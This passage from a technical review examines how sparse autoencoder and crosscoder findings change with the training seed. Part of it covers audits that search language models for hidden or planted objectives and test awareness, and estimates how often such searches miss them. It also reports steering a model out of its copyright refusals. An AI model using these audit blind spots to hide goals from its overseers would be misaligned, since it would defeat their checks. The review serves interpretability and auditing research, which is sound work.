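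Averaging effects over many prompts, as Marks and colleagues do, could also help, because a latent that drops below the cutoff on a few prompts would lose only part of its average effect. Li scores each token's graph separately.

### Latents near the cutoff and the model's output

If two graphs differ mainly in latents near the cutoff, the difference matters less when those latents hardly affect the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. Li reports one relevant result, from a test on a single pair of public SAEs.

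The task was subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The author near the cabinets". Li scaled down or removed one active latent at layer 3 and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form. Li tried to predict this change from the graph in two ways. The standard prediction keeps the set of active latents fixed. The other reapplies the TopK rule to the predicted scores, so latents can become active or inactive. Li wrote the predicted coefficients into the model at layer 4 and ran the rest of the model.

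Applying the TopK rule again gave much better predictions of the coefficients. On ordinary text, it cut the median error for removing a latent from 0.739 to 0.121, relative to the size of the true change. But it gave worse predictions of the output:

| Prediction | Mean error in verb preference |
|---|---|
| Active set fixed | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Exact new coefficients | 0.269 |
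| TopK rule applied again | 0.285 |

The newly active latents accounted for only 0.08 of the true change in the output, counting only effects that line up with that change. Adding these latents to the standard prediction raised its error from 0.146 to 0.247, so they do affect the output, but mostly in ways that have little to do with the true change.

The cause is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. When one latent replaces another at the cutoff, the reconstruction jumps even if the activation barely moves. In the real model, the error changes at the same time and cancels most of the jump. Li's test keeps the old error, so the jump reaches the output. This is also why the exact coefficients do worse than predicting no change.

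Switching near the cutoff may therefore be largely an artefact of the dictionary, and two runs could differ in it even if they match on what drives the verb. That would make circuit findings more likely to hold across seeds, but the evidence is indirect, because Li didn't compare seeds in this test. The test also covers only one task on one small model.

The same missing part is a bigger problem for circuits that span several layers. Li predicted the effect of a change at layer 3 on the latents at layer 5 by passing the change through the latents at layer 4. The median error was 0.884, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Even with the exact coefficients at layer 4, it was 0.996. When Li passed the change in the activation itself through both blocks, the error fell to 0.053. A diagram that traces a path from latent to latent can therefore omit most of the effect unless it includes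 error nodes, as the diagrams by Marks and colleagues do. But an error node contains whatever a particular dictionary fails to reconstruct, so its contents can also change with the seed.

### Transcoders and single neurons

Many attribution graphs use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input through sparse latents, so it can stand in for a feedforward block when researchers trace a circuit. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, varying only the starting weights within each pair. They counted a latent as shared using an encoder-and-decoder rule like Paulo and Belrose's, with the same threshold of 0.7.

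Many shared latents were close copies of single neurons in the feedforward block. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron. They count each of the layer's 10,240 neurons twice, because positive and negative activations respond to different inputs.

| Latents in the transcoder | Shared | Copies of neurons | Both | Share of all activations from shared latents |
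|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider little more than doubles the number of shared latents. At 1 million latents, about 2% are shared, and nearly half of those are copies of neurons. About 91% of latents that copy a neuron recur in the other run, compared with about 1% of other latents.

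The starting weights explain some of the difference between seeds. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each trained encoder row with its random starting value. The median cosine was close to zero for latents that copy neurons, which means training had moved them far from their starting directions. For the other latents it was 0.48. Because each run starts from unrelated random directions, latents that keep much of their starting direction are unlikely to end up alike. Training was also fairly short, at about 490 million tokens, so longer training might make more of them match.

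JumpReLU transcoders, in which each latent has its own learned threshold, give a different result. Of 262,000 latents, about 67,000 were shared and only 13,000 were copies of neurons, so at least 54,000 shared latents were not copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these are. A TopK transcoder of the same width from the same code had only 28,000 shared latents, but only 83,000 of its latents ever fired in their check, compared with 202,000 for JumpReLU. If all the shared latents are among those that fired, about a third of the latents that fired were shared in each design. The claim that most reproducible latents are neurons is therefore limited to TopK, and even there it doesn't quite hold at the largest width.

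Across the public transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, copies of neurons made up at least 40% of circuit nodes in the last third of layers, with one exception at about 38%. In early layers, they made up no more than a third. If copies of neurons recur as reliably in these models as at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the later part of a transcoder circuit should be easier to reproduce than the earlier part.

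The edges may follow the same pattern. A graph built from transcoders replaces the derivatives of the feedforward block with those of the transcoder. In a public transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two sets of derivatives was about 0.3 at layer 22. The latents that copy neurons reached the same value on their own, while all other latents together reached only about 0.05. Edges through those other latents are therefore weak evidence of how the block responds to small changes, and there is less reason to expect these edges to have the same values in another run.

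A circuit that performs addition in Llama-3.1-8B looks likely to survive retraining. Earlier work traced it to 28 neurons at layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found corresponding latents in three public transcoders, and ablating their contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. They didn't retrain the transcoders, but the neurons are part of the model and don't change with the transcoder's seed.

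Researchers could also build graphs from the neurons directly, which removes the dictionary seed, but neurons miss some specific concepts. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the single latent or neuron that best detected it in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that activated the chosen latent most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. A circuit that depends on such a phrase may be much easier to see with a transcoder than with neurons.

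### Nodes, edges and behaviour can replicate separately

Requiring every node to recur is a strict test for a circuit, because each edge needs a match at both ends. About 20% of the latents in Li's SAEs at layer 3 have a counterpart at a cosine of 0.9. If the rate at layer 4 is similar and matches at the two ends are independent, about 4% of randomly chosen edges between these layers will match at both ends. The rate for a task circuit is probably higher, because researchers select its latents for their effect on the output, and stable latents tend to matter more for the model's predictions.

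A latent's close match in a second dictionary can also be inactive on the same token. Li found that when an active latent at the later layer had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.9, the counterpart was active at the same position in 84% of cases. In the other 16%, a graph of active latents would lack that node even though the second dictionary contains the counterpart.

Edge weights can change when both nodes match. Suppose $Jd$ and $e$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, so that the edge is 0.3. If the new run replaces $d$ with a direction at a cosine of 0.9, and the block preserves lengths and angles, the new edge can lie anywhere between

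$$0.3 \times 0.9 - 0.954 \times 0.436 = -0.15 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.954 \times 0.436 = 0.69$$

In the worst case, the edge changes sign or more than doubles. Most changes should be much smaller, because two directions in a 512-dimensional space can differ in many ways that don't affect a given edge. But a close match doesn't guarantee an edge of similar strength, particularly for weak edges. An effect can also survive without a close match. In the earlier example, no single latent in B matches A's latent, but two edges in B add up to the original effect.

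Behaviour is easiest to compare because faithfulness uses the same scale for every dictionary. The full model's performance doesn't depend on the SAE, and the empty circuit's doesn't either, because the average reconstruction and the average error always add up to the average activation. If circuits from two seeds both reach a faithfulness of 0.8 with 100 nodes, they preserve the same share of the model's performance.

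Circuits from two training seeds could be equally faithful but use different latents, just as two dictionaries can have the same reconstruction error. Error nodes make this easier, because they let a circuit use information that its latents don't capture. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A fair comparison between seeds would therefore report faithfulness with and without error nodes. It would also cover several circuit sizes, because a dictionary that splits one latent into three needs more nodes to preserve the same performance.

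People usually take away a coarser description of a circuit than its nodes and edges. For example, the Pythia circuit is described as subject detectors, clause-boundary detectors and verb promoters. These are groups of latents, so the description could remain correct if a new dictionary divided each group differently. Marks and colleagues also found that the circuit for relative clauses overlaps heavily with the one for prepositional phrases, and concluded that the models handle the two in mostly the same way. That conclusion could hold in a second dictionary with different latents, but the overlap could change if one dictionary merges two latents that the other keeps apart.

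To test this, researchers would need to retrain the dictionaries, find the circuit again from the same prompts, and compare its faithfulness with the original's. They would also need people who hadn't seen the first circuit to interpret the second. Li's experiments transfer graphs between seeds but don't rediscover a task circuit, and Marks and colleagues used one suite of SAEs for each model. On Pythia-70M, every extra seed would require 19 new SAEs, one for the embeddings and three for each of the model's six blocks.

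## Audit findings and discoveries made by reading latents

Researchers study circuits to learn how latents affect one another. In audits, they often have a simpler question, which is whether a model represents a certain thing at all, such as a hidden goal. They conclude either that the model represents it or that they found no sign of it. Retraining the sparse autoencoder with a new seed threatens the negative conclusion more than the positive one, because once researchers know what to look for, they can check a positive finding without the autoencoder.

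### How researchers audit a model with latents

Researchers usually start by running the model on a set of prompts and picking latents that stand out. They read the text that activates each latent most strongly and guess what it represents. Then they steer or ablate the latent to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

*AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, automates much of the search. It runs a version of Llama 3.3 70B on 50 prompts and uses a public SAE at layer 50 to find the 50 most active latents at each token. A second language model discards latents that describe low-level or syntactic patterns, along with tokens whose latents don't form a coherent group. An auditing agent then receives the remaining tokens and latents, with a description of each latent.

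The filter probably makes the evidence less dependent on the seed, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents more often respond to fragments of words. But the filter could also remove a latent that responds to a narrow trigger phrase.

Other audits compare two models, often the same model before and after fine-tuning. A common tool is the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes both models with one list of coefficients but gives each latent a separate direction in each model. If a latent's direction has almost no length in one model, researchers treat the latent as exclusive to the other. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) used a modified crosscoder to study ten models fine-tuned to have unusual behaviours. For each one, they ranked latents by how specific they were to the fine-tuned model, read the examples that most strongly activated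 the top three, and steered with those latents.

Anthropic also compared internal representations in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how signs that the model knew it was being tested emerged during training, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026). *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, as a test of whether auditors could find the root cause of a model's behaviour. SAEs were among the tools used in that study.

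### Confirming a positive finding

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a latent they hadn't expected. Steering against it stopped GPT-OSS from refusing requests for copyrighted text, although the model then mostly made the text up. Steering towards it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe. Anyone can check for the refusals by asking GPT-OSS for copyrighted text, and they would still occur if a retrained crosscoder lacked the latent.

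Researchers can also keep a latent's direction and test it separately. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with a crosscoder and found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. To check that each belonged to only one model, they trained a linear map between the two models' activations, without the crosscoder. They used the map to translate each direction and steered the other model with the result. Neither translated direction reproduced the behaviour, so both latents received the highest possible score for exclusivity.

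This supports only Jiralerspong and Bricken's narrow claim that Llama has no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's direction for agreement with the Party. They point out that Llama may still represent the concept.

This kind of check is also needed for claims that a latent exists in only one of the models being compared, because the crosscoder's training can produce latents that falsely appear to be specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty gave 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed a closer test.

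The penalty causes this in two ways. It increases with the length of a latent's direction in each model, so if the latent contributes less to the base model, training can shrink its base direction to zero even though the base activations still contain it. It can also lead the crosscoder to represent the same concept with one latent in the chat model and a different combination of latents in the base model.

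To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take the latent's chat direction $d_j^{chat}$ and its coefficients $f_j(x_i)$ and find the multiple that best fits the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i) \rVert_2^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{chat}$ in the same way from the chat activations, then divide the base model's value by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty had far fewer latents that falsely appeared specific to the chat model.

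Retraining with a new seed wouldn't have exposed this error. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in L1 crosscoders that another group had trained independently, so the false latents come from the method and would probably recur. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related case, in which latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones. The same gap appeared in artificial data when a crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true factors, and disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 factors, so it can come from how researchers train the crosscoder rather than from the models.

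### How often a search misses a latent

A failed search gives researchers nothing to test. The model may not represent the concept, or this training run may not have learned a latent for it. If a telltale latent appears in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ dictionaries all lack it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$, one dictionary misses the latent 70% of the time. Five dictionaries miss it $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the time.

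| Share of runs with the latent | Missed by one dictionary | Missed by five | Dictionaries needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 9 |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 59 |

The top row uses roughly the average reappearance rate that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, and the bottom row uses the highest rate at which they still call a latent unstable. More dictionaries help a lot with latents that appear fairly often but very little with those that almost never appear.

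Published reappearance rates probably overstate the chance that a run has a latent for the unknown concept an auditor is looking for, because researchers measure them on latents that one run has already found. If half of all concepts got a latent in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%, the auditor's concept would have a 50% chance of getting a latent in a given run. But nine tenths of the latents in any one run would belong to the first half, so their average reappearance rate would be $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

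The formula also assumes that every telltale latent has the same chance of appearing. If 30% of them appeared in every run and 70% in none, fifty dictionaries would miss the same 70% as one. Something like this could happen after narrow fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues argue that standard crosscoders consistently fail to find the changes it causes, because those changes are rare and representing them barely reduces the reconstruction error, so training uses the available latents for common patterns that both models share. Retraining with a new seed doesn't remove this bias toward common patterns.

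Auditors can also overlook a latent that is in the dictionary. If they recognize it half the time, their chance of finding it in any one dictionary falls from 30% to 15%, and they miss it in all five dictionaries 44% of the time. That figure assumes their mistakes are independent too, which is doubtful if the same people read every dictionary with the same theory in mind.

Requiring latents to replicate during the search makes an auditor more likely to miss them. If a latent has a 30% chance of appearing in each dictionary, an auditor who only considers latents found in at least three of five dictionaries would miss it 84% of the time. It makes more sense to follow up a suspicious latent from any dictionary and confirm it with behavioural tests or interventions.

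### Retrained crosscoders and planted objectives

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated their comparison of Llama and Qwen with two more seeds. Their crosscoder has 131,072 latents and makes 5% of them exclusive to one model. The broad latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs. The latent for American exceptionalism appeared in two runs, as did narrower latents for Chinese political positions on topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong.

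These latents came from the original run, so only the two new runs test whether they recur. The broad latent recurred in both, and each of the others recurred in one. That leaves a lot of uncertainty, since a latent that appears in only 22% of runs would still appear in both new runs about 5% of the time. Still, the result fits the idea that a single run finds large differences more reliably than small ones.

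The findings also depend on the crosscoder's design. When Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved only 1% or 3% of latents for exclusive use, they still found the two main latents but lost some of the narrower ones. With a standard crosscoder, which reserves none, they found only one version of the broad Party latent. They recommend the method as a first screen, followed by other tests, and note that most exclusive latents don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

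Wu and Che come closer to a repeated audit. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to pursue one of three objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, or advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Then they trained dictionaries with three seeds and ranked the latents by how much more active they were on text showing the objective than on control text.

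| Method | Average rank of the best latent for the objective | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 4,096 latents | 12 | 6 |
| Crosscoder comparing Mistral with Llama | 9 | 5 |
| SAE trained on what a shared dictionary can't reconstruct | 1 | 0 |

With an ordinary SAE, an auditor who read only the top ten latents could find the objective in one run and miss it in another. The standard deviations are for the average rank over the three objectives, so the rank for any single objective probably varies more. If the three ranks varied independently, a standard deviation of 6 in the average would mean about 10 for each. However, Wu and Che used a different set of prompts for each seed, so some of this variation comes from the prompts.

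The third method seems unaffected by the seed, since it ranked the right latent first in all six runs, three on Mistral and three on Qwen. It uses a dictionary trained on four other models to reconstruct as much of the target model's activations as possible, then trains a small SAE on the remainder. Wu and Che attribute its success to removing everything the models have in common. But the small SAE also trains on the audit transcripts. In the dessert example, 9,991 of its 17,056 training tokens come from transcripts about the planted objective, so it was very likely to learn a latent for desserts. The other two methods train on 400 million tokens, and Wu and Che don't separate the effect of the training data from that of the design.

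All three methods also start from prompts that bring out the planted objective. A real auditor wouldn't know which prompts to use. No published audit appears to have repeated a search for an unknown objective with several retrained dictionaries, so the miss rate for such a search is unknown.

### Four dictionaries for a neutrino model

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) repeated a search for concepts more thoroughly than most work on language models does. Their model, PolarBERT, estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. It condenses each event into a vector of 256 numbers. They trained four SAEs on these vectors, each with 1,024 latents and a different seed.

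For each concept, they looked for latents that separated events with the concept from events without it, then tested the candidates on new events. They also compared events that matched in other respects, such as the number of light pulses and the total charge, to check that a latent wasn't responding to those instead. Their score is the chance that the latent is more active on a random event with the concept than on a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

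| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright events with little noise: score | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| Lowest score on matched events | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.987 |
| Passed every control | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Events dominated by low-quality pulses: score | 0.840 | 0.748 | none found | 0.753 |
| Lowest score on matched events | 0.854 | 0.715 | none found | 0.731 |
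| Passed every control | yes | no | none found | no |

The main finding, the latent for bright events, has a counterpart in every run. It passes every control in three of the four runs and comes fairly close in the other. The latent for low-quality pulses is much less reliable. Using the same procedure on the same model, a group that trained only the first SAE would report it as a confirmed concept, while a group that trained only the third would report finding no such latent.

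The third dictionary still contains the low-quality concept, but it is spread across many latents. In every run, more than 100 latents become steadily more active as the share of low-quality pulses rises. The group had trained a second output to predict how wrong the direction estimate will be. Removing all of these latents at once lowered the predicted log error by between 0.085 and 0.093 in all four runs. Removing the single best latent lowered it by 0.059 in the first run but by only 0.011 and 0.015 in the second and fourth, too little to meet the group's criteria.

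Results from groups of latents can also be unreliable. Removing the latents that favour low-noise events had almost no effect on the direction estimate in three of four runs, but changed it by about 10 degrees in the fourth. The group in that run included a latent that the SAE needs for reconstruction in general, which the group's definition did not exclude.

Negative findings about what the model uses held up better. Removing the latent for bright events changed the error in the direction estimate by less than 0.05 degrees in every run. Removing a different latent, one loosely associated with brightness, changed the error by 11.6 to 14.8 degrees in every run. The intervention can therefore detect large effects, which makes the negative result more informative.

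### Concepts without a latent of their own

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also found concepts that no single latent represents well, although the model clearly contains the information. They measured how much of the variation in several properties of an event's shape a linear probe could explain from all 1,024 latents, and how much it could explain from the best one:

| Property | All latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the full result |
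|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 78% | 36% | 32 |
| Linearity | 53% | 12% | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 67% | 10% | 256 |
| Concentration of charge | 51% | 5% | 256 |

(The last column gives upper limits, because a different selection method might need fewer latents.)

An auditor who looked for a linearity latent would probably find nothing convincing and might conclude that the model doesn't use linearity. Training with more seeds may not help if every run spreads the concept over many latents. A linear probe on the original activations is a better check. It doesn't need a dictionary, but it needs labelled examples, which auditors can make only for goals they already suspect.

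A concept can also be missing from every dictionary at one layer and easy to find at another. The best latent for the depth of an event in the detector scored only 0.598 at PolarBERT's last layer, while a latent at layer 2 scored 0.986.

Findings also depend on the SAE's training objective. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained two SAEs only to preserve the direction estimate, and in both the best latent for bright, low-noise events scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. When they added reconstruction to the objective, the scores rose to about 0.87. The direction estimate hardly uses this concept, so training an SAE only to preserve that estimate does not reward learning it. Retraining with the same objective and more seeds would very likely give the same negative result, but that agreement would be weak evidence about whether the model represents the concept.

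### Ten autoencoders, one pattern of robustness

A discovery can also concern a pattern across a model's outputs, and these may depend less on the dictionary. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, studied ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls. For each class, Flovik found the autoencoder latent with the largest average activation and weakened the classifier's use of it. If $c_j$ is the latent's direction at position $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that position to class $i$, the edited weight is

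$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\max(0,\, 1 - \alpha|c_j|)$$

As $\alpha$ rises, the classifier's accuracy on the class stays steady and then drops sharply. The drop comes at a higher $\alpha$ for some classes than for others, which suggests that those classes depend less on their main latent.

Flovik trained ten autoencoders with different starting weights and data orders. Their latents differed, but the accuracy curves were nearly identical and the same classes were the hardest to suppress. Flovik concludes that, for a given training objective, the differences between classes come mainly from the classifier.

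The agreement is real, but the test is fairly easy because Flovik chose the main latent again in each run, so no particular latent had to recur. The study also doesn't report having matched latents between runs, so some of the apparent difference between dictionaries may only be a change in the order of the latents.

The method leaves little room for the seed in any case. For modest edits, the strength needed to cancel the evidence for class $i$ in an image with activations $x_j$ is approximately

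$$\alpha_{crit} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}x_j}$$

The weights and activations belong to the classifier. The autoencoder affects the threshold only through the weighted average of the sizes $|c_j|$, so two quite different directions can give the same threshold.

Changing the classifier had a much larger effect. Flovik fine-tuned several versions of ResNet-18 with different starting weights and training settings, and the class that was hardest to suppress varied between versions. Flovik could suppress every class almost completely in models trained with small batches, but some classes remained hard to suppress even with strong edits when the batches were large.

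## Checks for robustness to the training seed, and their cost

The experiments that show how results change with the dictionary can also serve as routine checks. The right check depends on the conclusion, since supporting a steering score takes different evidence from supporting a claim that a model has a latent for percent signs.

| Check | What it takes in | What it reports | What it protects |
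|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole analysis | Several dictionaries, with fixed prompts and selection rules | The final result for every dictionary | Steering scores, probing scores, circuit performance |
| Reappearance rate | One dictionary and several retrained ones | For each latent, the share of runs with a close match | Claims about particular latents |
| Random baseline | The same comparison with a random dictionary | How far agreement exceeds chance | Claims that dictionaries agree |
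| Matched interventions | A latent, its match and held-out inputs | The difference between their effects | Ablation and single-latent steering |
| Replication by role | A description of what the latent must do, and several dictionaries | Whether each dictionary has a latent or group that fits | Discoveries and audit findings |
| Pooling | Latents from several dictionaries | One merged dictionary | Searches that a single run might fail |

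### Repeating the whole analysis

The most general check is to train several SAEs that differ only in their seed and repeat every later step on each, including the choice of latents. The seed should set both the starting weights and the data order. Researchers should publish the result for every SAE, because reporting only the best one hides the variation.

Robustness checks also need to vary the SAE's own training seed. *PhysSAE* describes its measure of causal localisation as stable across seeds of the physics network, even though latents differ across SAE seeds. This stability is evidence about retraining the network. A reader would need the measure's spread across the three SAEs trained on one network to tell whether it depends on the SAE.

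### How many seeds are enough

Kendiukhov's steering experiment provides a worked example. The three dictionaries with 2,048 latents recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the lost brightness, compared with 64.3% for difference in means. Their mean is 57.4, and their standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{5.4^2 + 6.5^2 + 11.9^2}{2}} \approx 10.3$$

The 95% interval for the mean over all possible seeds is

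$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 57.4 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{10.3}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 57.4 \pm 26$$

The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The interval runs from about 32% to 83%, so three seeds can't show whether this type of dictionary steers better or worse than difference in means, but they do show that it beats a random vector, which recovered 13.4%.

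If the standard deviation stayed at 10.3, more seeds would narrow the interval as follows:

| Seeds | Multiplier $t$ | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±26 |
| 4 | 3.18 | ±16 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±13 |
| 8 | 2.36 | ±8.6 |
| 12 | 2.20 | ±6.6 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±4.8 |

The gap to the difference-in-means baseline is 6.9 points, so the interval excludes the baseline only with 12 or more seeds. If that is the true gap, an experiment with 12 seeds would detect it only slightly more than half the time. About 20 seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

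Detecting a larger gap takes fewer seeds. The three dictionaries with 8,192 latents averaged 30.6%, with an interval of about ±10 points, so they were clearly below the baseline.

Researchers can also pool runs from different settings. If seeds cause the same amount of variation at all three widths, the nine runs together give a standard deviation of about 8.5 and a multiplier of 2.45. The interval for the narrowest dictionaries then shrinks from ±26 to ±12 points without any extra training, although it still includes the baseline. Under the same assumption, two dictionaries with one run each would have to differ by about 29 points for the difference to be convincing.

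Scoring the same SAEs more often helps much less. With $n$ training runs and $m$ evaluations of each, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_{train}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{eval}^2}{nm}$$

and more evaluations reduce only the second term. If training varies the score by 10 points and evaluation by 3, three runs with one evaluation each give a standard error of 6.0 points. A hundred evaluations of each would lower it only to 5.8.

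Scores on standard benchmarks can vary a lot both between repeat evaluations of one SAE and between training seeds. Chanin evaluated one SAE five times to calculate how far apart two single scores must be to exceed evaluation noise. The threshold was 0.035 for SAEBench's usual single-latent probing test and 0.004 for a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. In a comparison of four similar SAE designs with three training seeds each, the differences between designs were clearly larger than chance on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. Chanin calls three seeds the minimum for dividing the variance among its sources and warns that the resulting shares are imprecise.

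### Reappearance rates and random baselines

Researchers making a claim about a particular latent can report its reappearance rate, as Gerasimov and colleagues do. A few runs give only a rough estimate. A latent that appears in four out of four other runs could have a true rate as low as 47%, since $0.47^4$ is about 0.05. To raise that lower bound to 95%, it would have to appear in 59 out of 59. But because most latents in the GPT-2 experiment recur either nearly always or almost never, researchers should still be able to classify most of them correctly with a handful of runs.

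Recurrence rates are easier to interpret alongside how often each latent fires. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, matched latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. An average over the whole dictionary could therefore be high even if the rare latents an auditor cares about recur poorly.

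A random baseline shows how much agreement the matching procedure produces by itself. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends a separate baseline for each stability score, along with checks of activations and downstream effects. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Five dictionaries give ten pairs, but each dictionary belongs to four of them, so one unusual run changes four scores. An error bar calculated as if the ten scores were independent will usually be too narrow.

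Random directions test only the matching. To test whether stable latents reflect anything the model has learned, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones. Automated descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. Reappearance across seeds distinguished the trained model from the random one much better than description scores did.

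### Matched interventions and replication by role

If a conclusion depends on ablating one latent, Li's layer error, computed on held-out inputs, is a useful first screen because it takes little compute. The output test takes more, but is worth running for pairs near the 0.25 bound and for any pair that the main conclusion depends on. Li includes only latents active on at least eight images in each of two separate sets, which avoids judging a pair on one or two examples.

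The screen saves a lot of computation. In one of Li's settings, ablating each of 640 latents and 2,560 matches on 500 images takes up to 1.6 million runs through the later layers. The screen needs only one pass per image up to the SAE's layer.

A finding can survive retraining even if latents don't match one-to-one between dictionaries. For the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues defined a role, such as responding to bright events with little noise, and looked in each dictionary for a latent that fills it. They extended the search to dictionaries of other widths and sparsity levels, and every one contained a latent for bright events that passed the controls, with validation scores between 0.84 and 0.99. A second latent, for low-noise events, scored lower, at 0.68 to 0.74 across the four seeds, but passed every control in three of them.

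A search through 1,024 latents will often find one that fits a loose description. Researchers should therefore set the criteria before examining the second dictionary and test the chosen latent on new data. They could also run the same search with shuffled labels to see how often it succeeds by chance.

### Building one dictionary from several runs

Researchers can combine the SAEs from several runs instead of using the extra runs only to check the first. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, going through them in order and adding each one only if its cosine similarity with every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

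The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one. The selected latents were mostly stable, even when the pool came from only a few source SAEs. An SAE built from the latents that reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialised SAE trained on the same 2 million tokens. Even this brief training made some of the selected latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

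The pooled SAE's benchmark scores are harder to interpret. The last column below gives Chanin's smallest reliable difference for the same test, or for the nearest available setting:

| SAEBench test | Standard SAE | Pooled SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.035 |
| Automated description | 0.818 | 0.850 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading clue | 0.269 | 0.258 | 0.031 |
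| Disrupting one class without others | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Only the improvement in descriptions exceeds the evaluation noise. Chanin measured that noise on a Gemma SAE, so the estimate is only a rough guide for GPT-2, and it leaves out variation between training runs. Chanin also advises against using the last two tests. Scores on both could fall as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones on the test of removing a misleading clue.

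Selecting latents from the pool by how often they reappear across runs suits researchers who want a set that others can reproduce. It is a poor choice for an audit because it discards the rare latents that a single run is most likely to miss. An auditor would do better to search the full pool before this selection.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the latents and combine the SAEs' outputs. Their "naive bagging" averages the reconstructions of $J$ SAEs with different starting weights:

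$$\hat{h} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat{h}^{(j)}$$

Averaging the reconstructions of $J$ SAEs is the same as putting all their latents into one large dictionary and dividing every coefficient by $J$. The other method, boosting, trains the SAEs one after another, each on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, and adds up their reconstructions.

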